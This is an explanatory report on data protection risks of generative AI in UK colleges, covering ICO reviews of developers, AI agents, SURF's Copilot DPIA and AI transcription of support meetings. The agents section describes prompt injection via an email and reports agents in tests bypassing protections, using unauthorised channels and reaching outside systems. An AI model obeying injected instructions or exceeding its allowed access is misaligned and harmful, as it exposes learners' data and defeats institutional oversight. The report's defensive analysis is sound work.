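The ICO has mostly negotiated with developers. On 8 October 2026, after two years of scrutiny, it announced that ten of them had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All ten make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many other AI products run on.

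Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO originally chose 11 companies to review, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and whether they used higher-risk training data. The ICO paused its review of the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. That investigation is still under way.

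The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the different purposes for which it uses personal data while developing a model. It also reports that Apple has promised to add details on the purposes of its training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters to both its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment, in which a company weighs its reasons for using data against the interests of the people concerned.

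The ICO is monitoring whether the companies keep their commitments. Its announcement covers companies that have "made, or committed to make" changes, so a listed provider may not have finished making them. A college could ask its provider what changes it promised and by when.

The ICO's report, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*, is mainly about how companies build their models, and much less about what happens to a tutor's prompt. It still matters to people whom learners write about, such as a care-home resident in an apprentice's notes, who may never have used a chatbot. A privacy policy for non-users is one of the few documents a developer writes for people in that position, but it will help the resident only if somebody tells them it exists.

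Poireault reports that the ICO expects developers that train on personal data to identify a lawful basis, explain meaningfully what they do, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Yet the ICO acknowledges that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and it is raising the problem with the government. Colleges therefore depend on products whose development the regulator finds hard to reconcile with the law.

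Special category data, such as information on health or religion, is probably the hardest part. Jameson compares the British and EU positions in *Mind the gap* and observes that none of the legal conditions for using such data fits model development neatly. Developers collect so much text that they are likely to pick up some of this data anyway. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, suggests in draft guidelines that data collected incidentally from the web may sometimes fall outside the strict prohibition. The collection would have to be unintentional, hard to foresee and similar to a search engine's work, and the company would have to prevent the data from spreading. This reasoning seems unlikely to cover a support plan that a tutor uploads to a chatbot.

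Negotiation has advantages over fines. Italy's fine took well over a year to impose and was overturned in court, while the ICO (2026) reported in January that its work had led Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to change their generative AI products. The ICO has also said it will intervene where companies expose people to avoidable harm. But a college cannot easily check whether a company has kept a promise to a regulator.

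### When an agent can open the college's files

A chatbot without access to other systems receives only what a person gives it. An AI agent can carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, shared folders and learner records, so it may collect much of its information itself. Data minimisation then depends on which systems the agent can open, rather than on a tutor cutting an essay down to two sentences.

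Suppose a tutor asks an agent to contact the employers of apprentices who have missed two classes. The agent finds three names in the register and searches the tutor's mailbox for explanations. One apprentice has written to the tutor in confidence about a miscarriage. The agent drafts a considerate email to the employer that gives this as the reason for the absence. It has used only information the tutor may see, and it has done roughly what the tutor asked. If it sends the email without showing the tutor the draft, the college has disclosed health data to someone with power over the apprentice's job.

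The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points to this kind of problem in the ICO's scenarios for agentic AI. Some risks come from agents that work badly, but an agent that works as designed can still raise significant privacy concerns. Better technology will not remove these concerns, because the agent in the example needed a rule about information shared in confidence more than it needed greater skill.

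AI agents also make old mistakes in a college's file permissions more serious. Somebody may have shared a folder of safeguarding notes with all staff years ago without anyone noticing, because nobody had a reason to open it. An agent that searches everything its user can read may find the folder within seconds.

Outsiders can exploit this access through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read. An email from a supposed applicant might contain instructions for the agent to find and forward recent enrolment forms. The model receives the tutor's request and the email in the same prompt, and it cannot always separate the tutor's instructions from those in the email. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could have extracted an organisation's data by sending an email, without the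 recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no evidence that it had affected customers.

Agents have also gone beyond their limits without an attacker. The ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. According to DIGIT, some agents reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. None of these reports concerns a college, but they are a good reason to set limits in the systems an agent uses, since an agent may not follow a written instruction to stay out of a folder.

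The college remains responsible for what its agents do with personal data. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports the ICO's view that organisations can control which actions an agent may take and what information it may access. A cautious college might start with an agent that can read timetables but not learner records and cannot send anything without staff approval, and keep a log of what the agent opens. Restricting access should come first, because approval is a weak safeguard if a busy tutor approves forty drafts without checking them.

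The rules are likely to become more specific. In a six-week call for evidence that closed on 20 November 2026, the ICO asked developers, organisations that use agents and other experts how they manage the data protection risks of agents. The answers will inform guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, both of which the ICO (2026) had included in its plans in May. Colleges can apply existing law without waiting for either. The ICO already describes data protection compliance as a minimum threshold for anyone who develops or deploys an agent.

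### What an institutional contract covers

An institutional contract is most useful against a developer's reuse of learners' work. It can rule out training on prompts, which also removes the risk that a later model will reproduce them, and it provides accounts that the college can search. In 2025, the preservation order also exempted ChatGPT Edu customers, but that was because of how the judge framed the order, and no contract can guarantee that another court will make the same exception.

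A contract cannot prevent every breach or replace the college's own legal checks. It also does not justify entering a learner's medical history, or determine whether the college may upload work in which a learner holds the copyright. If an agent misuses access that the college gave it, the college may be held responsible for the result even if the provider has kept to the contract.

Terms can also change during a contract. According to ConductAtlas, the May 2026 revision that gave administrators access to conversations also widened OpenAI's exception to deletion, so OpenAI may now keep data for longer in some cases where the law does not require it. A college that assessed the product in 2025 would have to reassess it, and would need someone responsible for checking for such changes.

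The contract also covers only the accounts the college supplies. If the approved tool is slow, or rejects files that ChatGPT accepts, some tutors will go back to their personal accounts, where consumer terms apply.

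## The Dutch privacy assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot for education

A contract limits what an AI company may do with a college's data, but hardly any college could check for itself what the company's software does. SURF, an IT cooperative whose members include vocational colleges and universities, has done this for the whole Dutch education sector. In 2024 it worked with the consultancy Privacy Company on a DPIA of Microsoft 365 Copilot. It published the results that December and, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024), advised school boards not to use the product for now.

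Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. SURF assessed the paid education version, which can search an institution's own documents and email for material to use in its answers. Cursor's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s Copilot* reports that Eindhoven University of Technology and twenty other institutions had already begun a pilot under SURF's coordination in May 2024. Strictly, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) should have come first, but assessors need a working installation to test.

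SLM Rijk, the unit that manages the Dutch government's big software suppliers, assessed Copilot in parallel. Its memo *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) concluded that government bodies could not yet use the product lawfully.

### How the assessors worked

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) starts by mapping where the data goes. Suppose a tutor asks Copilot what the college has agreed with an employer about a work placement. Copilot looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, which connects an organisation's files, emails and chats. It passes what it finds to a language model with the tutor's question, then shows her the answer. Microsoft states in its product documentation that the question, the retrieved material and the answer all stay within its Microsoft 365 service. Microsoft separately receives diagnostic data about how people use the service and how well it runs.

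Privacy Company next tested what data the software sends. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that the company intercepted network traffic while using Copilot on Windows, on Macs and in a browser. It recorded 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic messages software sends about its activity. Assessors can compare these recorded events with the supplier's documentation, though the number of types alone doesn't measure intrusion.

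The assessors also asked Microsoft for the data it held about people's use of Copilot, as any user has the right to do. This is probably the easiest part of the method for a college to copy, because it needs only a test account, a week or two of ordinary use, and somebody to read the reply closely.

Then they had to decide who is responsible for what. Writing on SURF's behalf, Gelpke, Brugman and Kornilova (2026) explain in *EDPB DPIA Template consultation* that each institution using the product is a controller, and SURF is not. Microsoft is the processor for Copilot itself, but by default Copilot could also send searches to Bing, where Microsoft is a controller and may use the data for its own commercial purposes. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, therefore advises administrators to switch Bing off, but warns that Copilot's answers then become less accurate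 because they rest on older information. Switching Bing off thus reduces one risk but increases another, and a college has to decide which matters more for its intended use.

Assessors rate each risk by how likely the harm is and how severely it would affect the person. A wrong date in a staff meeting summary is quite likely but does little damage. A false statement that a learner has a criminal record is much rarer, but it could lose them a nursery placement, so it may still count as a high risk. Careful assessors can disagree about these ratings. Gelpke and colleagues note that many organisations struggle with this step, and asked the European Data Protection Board for more guidance on it in the Board's DPIA template.

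Gelpke and colleagues also think that accidents and unlawful events belong mainly in a separate security assessment, because the law on DPIAs concerns the risks of the processing itself. The distinction is useful for Copilot because its worst risks arise when the product is working normally. They recommend consulting the people affected before the data protection officer gives advice, so that the officer can consider their views. If a college consults learners only after everyone else has signed, their views are unlikely to change much.

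Finally, the assessors listed measures for each risk, some for Microsoft and some for the institutions.

### The four high risks

The first DPIA was 213 pages long and identified four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. SURF said it would withdraw its negative advice if Microsoft dealt adequately with the four high risks. IBD's summary, which draws on the government's version of the assessment, gives the reasons for each.

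The assessment raised a concern about people's right to see their data. Microsoft's replies about the use of Copilot were incomplete and hard to understand, and an organisation needed an expensive licence to retrieve the data easily. If a tutor asked her college for everything Copilot had recorded about her, the college would be legally required to answer but would have no good way to do so.

Another risk was that Copilot could generate wrong or incomplete personal data. Microsoft displayed a warning under every answer, but the assessors thought too many users would still miss mistakes about people, partly because a chat window encourages trust. Microsoft said the answers were becoming more reliable but did not show its measurements. It was also unclear how Microsoft's content filter worked, and whether it suppressed subjects that are controversial elsewhere but ordinary in Europe.

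PPC Land reports that, in testing for the later update, Copilot answered a question about international data transfers by suggesting five recent scientific papers with different titles. All five cited the same source, one of ten articles stored in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. Copilot also invented papers. A user who checks only that an answer has a source would have accepted all five, and a tutor could make the same mistake with a claim about a learner that links to a real but irrelevant file.

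The remaining two risks concerned diagnostic data. Microsoft had not published exactly which personal data it collected about people's use of Copilot, and nobody outside the company could tell whether it kept fragments of their prompts. Changing the privacy settings for diagnostic data did not affect this collection. Without knowing what Microsoft collected about its staff, a college could hardly explain it to them.

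Microsoft could also keep this data for as long as the user remained a customer, plus 180 days. For somebody who stays in the same job, that could exceed ten years. The data was pseudonymised, with codes replacing names, but a long enough record of when and how a person works may reveal who they are.

The assessors had recommended not using Copilot until Microsoft fixed these problems. IBD narrowed this to not using it for personal data, since a task such as drafting a notice about a local event carries little or no risk. That advice is sensible for a simple chatbot but harder to follow with a tool that chooses its own source material, because a tutor who asks for a harmless summary does not know in advance whose emails Copilot will read. Diagnostic data also accumulates whatever the tutor asks about.

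### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft answered in a letter to SLM, which Belghmidi published for the company in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. It set itself a deadline of 4 April 2025. Microsoft committed to a retention period of no more than 18 months, except for security or legal reasons. Its commitment on accuracy was much vaguer, consisting largely of promises to discuss approaches and investigate options. Microsoft also wrote that it understood SLM would amend the DPIA to reflect that the concerns had been addressed.

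Later in 2025, de Ranitz, in *Microsoft Update*, said that Microsoft had addressed all four concerns and that it shared responsibility for accuracy with customers. The assessors agreed only in part. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (September 2025) rated two risks as medium and nine as low.

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft did | Rating in September 2025 |
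|---|---|---|
| Poor access to usage data | Explained the gaps in its replies and improved access | Low |
| Inaccurate personal data in answers | Promised changes to the interface and added a filter | Medium |
| Unclear diagnostic data | Published fuller documentation | Low |
| Long retention of diagnostic data | Set a limit of 18 months | Medium |

SURF then stopped advising against Copilot and instead advised institutions to be cautious and weigh the risks of each type of use. The low ratings hold only if the institution itself takes the recommended measures. It has to write a clear policy on generative AI, choose the privacy-friendly settings, block Bing and seriously monitor the quality of work done with Copilot. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data or faulty filtering.

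Microsoft's new Workplace Harms filter illustrates why the accuracy risk stayed at medium. The filter is meant to stop Copilot from judging or evaluating employees based on their workplace communications. PPC Land reports that, at the time of the update, Microsoft had published four sentences about the filter's purpose and customers could not adjust it. The description refers to employees, so the filter may not stop Copilot from calling a learner lazy.

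SURF had planned to reassess Copilot after six months. Microsoft reported the outcome on 27 May 2026, more than eight months after the update, in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026). It said that SURF's and SLM's advice was unchanged and that the same two medium risks remained. The company believes that organisations can use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR. On accuracy, it argues that Copilot supports users and does not make decisions for them, so they should review its answers in context. On retention, it says that it keeps diagnostic data no longer than necessary and that this data contains no customer data.

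Microsoft's reply on accuracy is reasonable for a tutor who asks about a learner she teaches every week, since she will probably notice a mistake. It is much weaker for a manager reading about someone they have never met, which is when Copilot saves the most time. On retention, Microsoft does not address the assessors' main worry, which is that a year and a half of records about one person's working habits is personal data even if the logs contain no essays or emails.

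### A folder of disciplinary letters

Copilot also creates a risk that Microsoft cannot remove. Microsoft states that Copilot draws only on material the user has permission to view, and that customers must therefore set those permissions properly. IBD warns that Copilot may reach badly protected SharePoint documents even when the user lacks the necessary access. This seems to contradict Microsoft's statement, but IBD probably means users whom the system allows to open files they should not read.

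In a hypothetical case, a head of student services put forty disciplinary letters in a SharePoint folder in 2023 for three panel members who needed them before a hearing. One member could not open the link, so the head of student services shared the folder with all staff. She then forgot about it, and nobody else looked at it.

In 2026 a business tutor with a Copilot licence prepares for a progress review and asks, "What should I know about Jordan?" Copilot finds a letter accusing Jordan of stealing a laptop. The panel dismissed the allegation a week later, but the letter recording that decision is in a different folder, which only the panel can open. Copilot's answer is that Jordan faced disciplinary action for theft, and it links to the first letter, which is genuine.

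The tutor had permission to open the letter, so Copilot followed the college's settings. But it still showed the tutor an allegation they did not need to see, and left out the fact that cleared Jordan. If the tutor then hesitates to recommend Jordan for a placement, Jordan may never learn why.

If sixty tutors prepare reviews every term, an assessor might rate this harm as fairly likely, and as serious because it could affect somebody's career. Those ratings make it a high risk. The college could make the harm much less likely by restricting the folder and deleting letters it no longer needs, but the harm would be just as serious if it happened.

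Before anyone receives a licence, an administrator can list the folders that all staff may open, then sign in as an ordinary tutor and search for phrases such as "final warning" or "safeguarding". IBD also recommends giving no Copilot licence to staff whose accounts can reach sensitive personal data. This would protect files in the personnel department, but it would not have helped Jordan, because nobody realised that the tutor's account could reach such data.

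Another safeguard is to label sensitive documents and block Copilot from using them. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes rules that do this, and a recent change that lets an organisation add a link to its own compliance information when Copilot refuses. Labelling takes a great deal of work, though, and forgotten folders are unlikely to be labelled. IBD found that most Dutch municipalities had not labelled their documents, and the consultant's guide *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* cites cases where labels failed.

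Colleges are not alone in this. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering". *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, a software vendor that may benefit from this fear, so the exact share deserves some suspicion.

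### Why assess together

Assessing Copilot is a lot of work for a college to do on its own. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Yacomine, 2024), the ICO's draft for a pilot with about 30 users, is 169 pages long, including some guidance from the template. The Danish government's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is 245 pages long and reached its second version within three months. It would be wasteful for every college in a country to produce its own assessment.

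Pooling the work also gives colleges access to more expertise. Few colleges employ anyone who can intercept and interpret network traffic, and members can share what they already know about a product or supplier. Gelpke and colleagues point out that suppliers benefit too, because they answer one set of questions instead of dozens of nearly identical ones. The Dutch data protection authority has endorsed the approach.

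The strongest argument is probably bargaining power. A single college that objected to Microsoft's retention period would not have changed it. SURF and SLM together obtained a written deadline and a limit that Microsoft applied across its Microsoft 365 products, so a college in Leeds benefits as well. There are precedents. In 2018 the Dutch government found that Microsoft Office did not meet all the GDPR's requirements, and Rijksoverheid's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019) records that Microsoft had agreed to an improvement plan before the findings came out. More recently, Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reports that SURF found 14 high risks in personnel software from the Dutch company AFAS, which then adapted the product.

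That power has limits, since a threat to leave is not very credible when nobody can leave. Van den Beukel's *Can universities still free themselves from the grip of Big Tech?* quotes Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, who put the university's dependence on a single American supplier at almost 90%. This may partly explain why Microsoft made concessions on documentation and retention but has still not fully satisfied the assessors on accuracy.

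SURF is also building an alternative called SURF AI, which it plans to open to vocational colleges and universities from January 2027 (SURF, 2026). The service appears to grow out of EduGenAI, which Privacy Company assessed during development. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on EduGenAI* (2025) lists 12 known risks, but the consultants could not yet test the accuracy of the service's answers. That gap lends some support to Microsoft's description of Copilot as the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full DPIA. But assessing a service during development is useful because the developers can still change the design easily.

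### What a college still has to assess

A shared DPIA goes out of date quickly. Dr. Datenschutz's *Microsoft 365* reports that Microsoft revised its data protection terms on 1 November 2026, five months after the last reassessment, and added a notification clause that has raised questions among specialists. Microsoft has also used a new subprocessor, another company that handles data on its behalf, since January 2026. These changes don't necessarily make Copilot more dangerous, but somebody at each college has to notice them and judge whether they matter.

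In *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend* (van Gameren, 2026), the IT director of Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences explains that the university restricted Copilot because changes in the terms and features meant it could no longer vouch for safe use. The university appears to have restricted the version included in its Microsoft package, which SURF's DPIA of the paid add-on does not cover. Staff may not know that the two products differ, because both are labelled "Copilot".

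The University of Twente reached a different decision about the paid version. Kuipers (2026), in *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*, reports that the university planned to give 250 staff access from the end of September 2026, although SURF still saw privacy risks. Its security chief reasoned that many people were already using AI, and that it was better to provide a safe tool than to obstruct them. The university expects to review staff use at the end of the year. Both decisions are defensible, and SURF's advice allows either.

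SURF states that its assessment cannot replace an institution's own. Further education colleges in particular need to assess uses that it left out. The assessors excluded children's use because Microsoft did not offer the paid licence to under-18s, and they did not study what happens when a tutor uses Copilot on a college's files about 16-year-olds. A DPIA also does not settle every question of fairness. SLM Rijk started a separate assessment of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, but paused it because the method did not fit.

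A British college without a cooperative like SURF could start from the Dutch findings and from Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025), a template that leaves responsibility with the customer. It would then have to add details that only the college knows: which staff will use Copilot and for what, which folders are open to everyone, how long it keeps old letters, and who will deal with a learner's complaint. It would also need to separately assess any especially sensitive use, such as drafting support plans from recorded meetings.

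## Support plans for learners with additional needs, drafted from meeting recordings

Cardiff and Vale College uses AI to help write individual development plans (IDPs), which set out the support that Welsh learners with additional learning needs should receive. According to Estyn's brief description, AI tools transcribe the planning meeting, summarise it and extract the agreed actions. Staff verify the summary before an AI tool formats it as a plan. Staff then review the plan, and the college approves it through its usual quality checks.

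Estyn reports that this has significantly reduced administrative work and helps the college respond to rising demand. It does not report how many errors staff find, what learners think of their plans, or which tools the college uses and on what terms. The plans may well be good, but the safety of the process depends on how often the software makes mistakes about a meeting and how often staff notice them. Most of the evidence on both comes from medicine and social work.

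### What a recording picks up

Suppose Megan, a 17-year-old with dyslexia, meets her tutor, the support coordinator and her mother to plan the second year of her childcare course. They discuss her reading, her anxiety medication, her mother's depression and her brother's arrest.

| Step | What the college or its provider then holds | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Four voices, for the whole meeting | Megan's and her mother's health, and the brother's arrest |
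| Transcript | The same conversation as text, with speaker labels | The same, but much easier to search and copy |
| Summary and actions | New sentences written by software | Whatever health details the tool selected, misattributed or invented |
| Draft plan | A formatted document, perhaps from a second AI company | The details that staff left in after checking the summary |
| Approved plan | Copies for tutors, the exams office and possibly the local authority | Megan's needs, and her family's problems if nobody removed them |

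The health details about Megan and her mother are special category data. The arrest is criminal offence data, a separate category with similar protection. Megan's brother is not in the room and probably does not know about the recording. A coordinator taking notes by hand might have written only "difficult year at home".

The voices may also be special category data. A tool that recognises Megan by her voice is using biometric data to identify her, but one that only separates "Speaker 1" from "Speaker 2" probably isn't.

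Some organisations see AI transcription as less of a change. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a 2026 webinar from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway Council compares the council's transcription tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. He argues that the council is collecting the same data as before and using it for the same purposes. That is fair when a social worker dictates notes after a visit, but much less convincing when the visit itself is recorded, because the recording includes everything a note-taker would have left out. The tool also selects which parts of a conversation matter, which a typist doesn't do.

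### How often the notes are wrong

The most detailed recent test is of AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products. AI models looked for errors and then challenged each suspected one, and doctors checked samples of the results. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Two products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where no examination could have happened. In another case, a clinician withdrew a treatment during the conversation and two products recorded it as given. Similarly, if a support coordinator offers Megan a laptop and then remembers that there is no budget for one, the laptop could still appear in the list of agreed actions.

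The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A college that hears an accuracy figure from a supplier should ask who counted the errors and how. It should also ask how the AI compares with people, who make mistakes too. Fox and colleagues cite one supplier's study that found invented content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of notes written by doctors.

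In AI-generated notes, omissions are usually more common than inventions. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven products on eight consultations performed by actors, and omissions made up 83.8% of the errors. An invention was more likely to be serious, but omissions were so numerous that they accounted for 60% of the serious errors. The products did well on a headache with a clear diagnosis and badly on a rash with an uncertain one. Their summaries were about the same length whether the consultation took five minutes or eleven. If college tools behave similarly, a summary of an hour's hesitant discussion about what helps Megan will leave out a great deal.

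Those tests finished in January 2025, and products have changed since. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 356 notes of their own real appointments in 2024 and reported omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The equivalent error in Megan's plan would be to record her mother's depression as Megan's.

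Social work conversations are closer to college support meetings, but nobody has measured error rates for them in the same way. At the CELCIS webinar, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, described 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used these tools. One had found symptoms of suicidal ideation in a record that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Others had found wrong names, or records that included remarks about pets and the weather but left out a child's distress at home.

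Bias can be harder to see than an invented symptom. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised case notes. A reviewer who reads only Megan's plan cannot tell whether the same facts about a boy would have produced a stronger one.

### Accents, impaired speech and interpreters

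Transcripts may be least accurate for the learners who most need an accurate plan. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested speech recognition on English learners from India, Indonesia and Latin America. Whisper, a widely used OpenAI model, got about 10% of words wrong for the Indian speakers and 16% for the Latin Americans. Whisper and a commercial service each missed or misspelled about a fifth of names and similar terms, which in a support meeting could include the name of a medicine or a specialist.

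Whisper also dropped nearly every "um" and "uh". This makes a transcript easier to read, but it can hide hesitation, and a learner who says "um... yes" to a proposal may not really agree.

Husain and colleagues work for a language-learning company, and their own adapted model did best on names. They did not test native speakers, and most of their reference transcripts came from another AI model, so the study does not show how much worse the results are for these learners than for others.

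The gap is clearer for people with dysarthria, a difficulty controlling speech that can result from cerebral palsy. Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*. The best had word error rates of around 1% to 2% for speakers with mild dysarthria, but every service exceeded 51% for those with severe dysarthria. The study had only eight speakers, all wearing headsets, and newer models may do better. Still, a college should not assume that a tool that works for the coordinator will also work for a learner with cerebral palsy who is sitting far from the microphone.

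Training a speech recognition system on one person's voice can reduce errors in transcribing that person's speech. Huber and Kernahan (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, reduced one speaker's word error rate to 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings and to 9.7% with about 100 hours. Few colleges could do this, and those that did would have to collect hours of a disabled learner's speech to transcribe a meeting that someone could have minuted instead.

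Meetings with an interpreter add another source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) reports on staged Spanish-English consultations with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. One AI scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and another carried 12. In one consultation, the patient said in Spanish that they did not hear well, the interpreter left this out, and one scribe recorded "no other hearing problems". The same scribe sometimes recovered details the interpreter had missed, such as a child's wheezing. But wrongly recording that a learner hears well would be a very serious error in a support plan.

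### How Megan could lose her extra time

Megan has 25% extra time in exams because of her dyslexia. In the meeting she says, "I don't use the extra time in maths, but I'd never finish a written paper without it." The AI summary reads, "Megan does not use her extra time." The tool therefore lists no action for the exams office.

The tutor reads the summary and six others that evening. The sentence is grammatical, mildly encouraging, and close to something Megan actually said. A manager who was not at the meeting then approves the plan because every section is complete.

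In the spring, an exams officer who has never met Megan gathers evidence for exam adjustments. Awarding bodies commonly expect a college to show that a learner needs an adjustment and normally works that way. Megan's approved plan suggests that she doesn't, so the officer does not request the extra time. She loses an extra half hour on a two-hour written paper and leaves the last question blank. Her mark looks as if she didn't revise, so nobody goes back to the plan, and next year's coordinator may copy the sentence into a new plan.

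Megan might have caught the mistake if someone had shown her the plan in a form she could read easily. She might also have assumed that the college knew best, or found three pages of formal prose too tiring to check.

### Why staff miss errors in a finished draft

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A polished draft probably encourages this because it looks as if somebody has already done the thinking.

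The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

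Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

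Training in AI does not fully prevent people from being misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed written cases. Those who received sound ChatGPT advice scored 84.9%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%.

Unlike these doctors, a tutor was at the meeting and can remember it, which may make the bias weaker in a college, at least if she checks the draft the same day. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, but warns that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

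"A member of staff reviews every plan" can also describe very different amounts of work. Bruff reported at the CELCIS webinar that some social workers spent two minutes on a record, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. None thought errors remained in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in their colleagues' records. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use AI notes, points out that review works only if the reviewer is good at it and actually does it, and argues that published studies have measured neither.

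A real review of a support plan would start before the AI draft appears. After the meeting, the coordinator could spend two minutes writing down the main decisions from memory, then compare her list with the draft. This is the best protection against omissions, because reading the draft alone may not reveal what it left out. She would use the recording to check the entries where an error could do most harm, such as diagnoses, medication, exam adjustments and promised support. Then she would go through the plan with the learner, reading it aloud if necessary, and ask what is wrong or missing rather than "Are you happy with this?", which invites a yes.

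The reviewer also needs time in her timetable and the authority to discard a draft. A manager could check a few plans each term against their recordings and count the mistakes that the first reviewer missed. Counting edits alone is less useful. Taylor and colleagues found that doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, but many of those notes may have needed no changes.

### Slow paperwork and what learners gain

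Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. On a one-year course, a learner whose plan arrives in January has already spent a term without the right support. Writing notes by hand takes time that staff could spend with learners, and a coordinator who is typing may miss Megan's reaction when her tutor mentions exams.

Dumfries and Galloway Council found that administration took up about a third of the working week of its children and families social workers. Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that the council's pilot of an AI tool in a different team, adult protection, saved staff up to nine hours a week on average, and that staff felt more present in conversations. The council has not yet repeated its original study of how staff spend their time, so the saving may look different after a year. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) reports that social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study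 were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about transcription, but argues that employers should protect some of the saved time for checking. If a college uses all of that time to give each coordinator more learners, the quality of the review will suffer.

AI may also catch things that people miss. In a two-week trial with four South Korean social workers, an AI scribe picked up information the workers had overlooked in interviews (Joung, Nam and colleagues, *Making Visible, Making Invisible*).

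Neurodivergent learners and those with literacy or language needs told Estyn that AI helped them break tasks down and work in ways that suited them. Inspectors also heard that it built their confidence. These learners were mostly describing study tools under their own control, which is different from having an AI system write an official account of their difficulties. But Megan could use an approved tool of this kind to hear her draft plan in plain English and then correct it. Pembrokeshire College already has a chatbot that helps staff check whether documents are accessible, which could be useful with support plans too.

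### A short impact assessment

A college needs to complete a DPIA before it records a planning meeting. In the DPIA, the college would state its purpose as producing accurate plans sooner and letting staff concentrate on the learner. "Saving time" would be too vague, because it would justify the tool even if the plans got worse.

The college then has to show that recording is necessary for that purpose, which is the hardest part. A coordinator could dictate a summary after the meeting, which would keep the family's voices and most of their private remarks out of the system, or write brief notes without names and have AI arrange them in the template. A college should try one of these first. If it is nearly as quick and the plans are as good, there is little case for recording the whole conversation.

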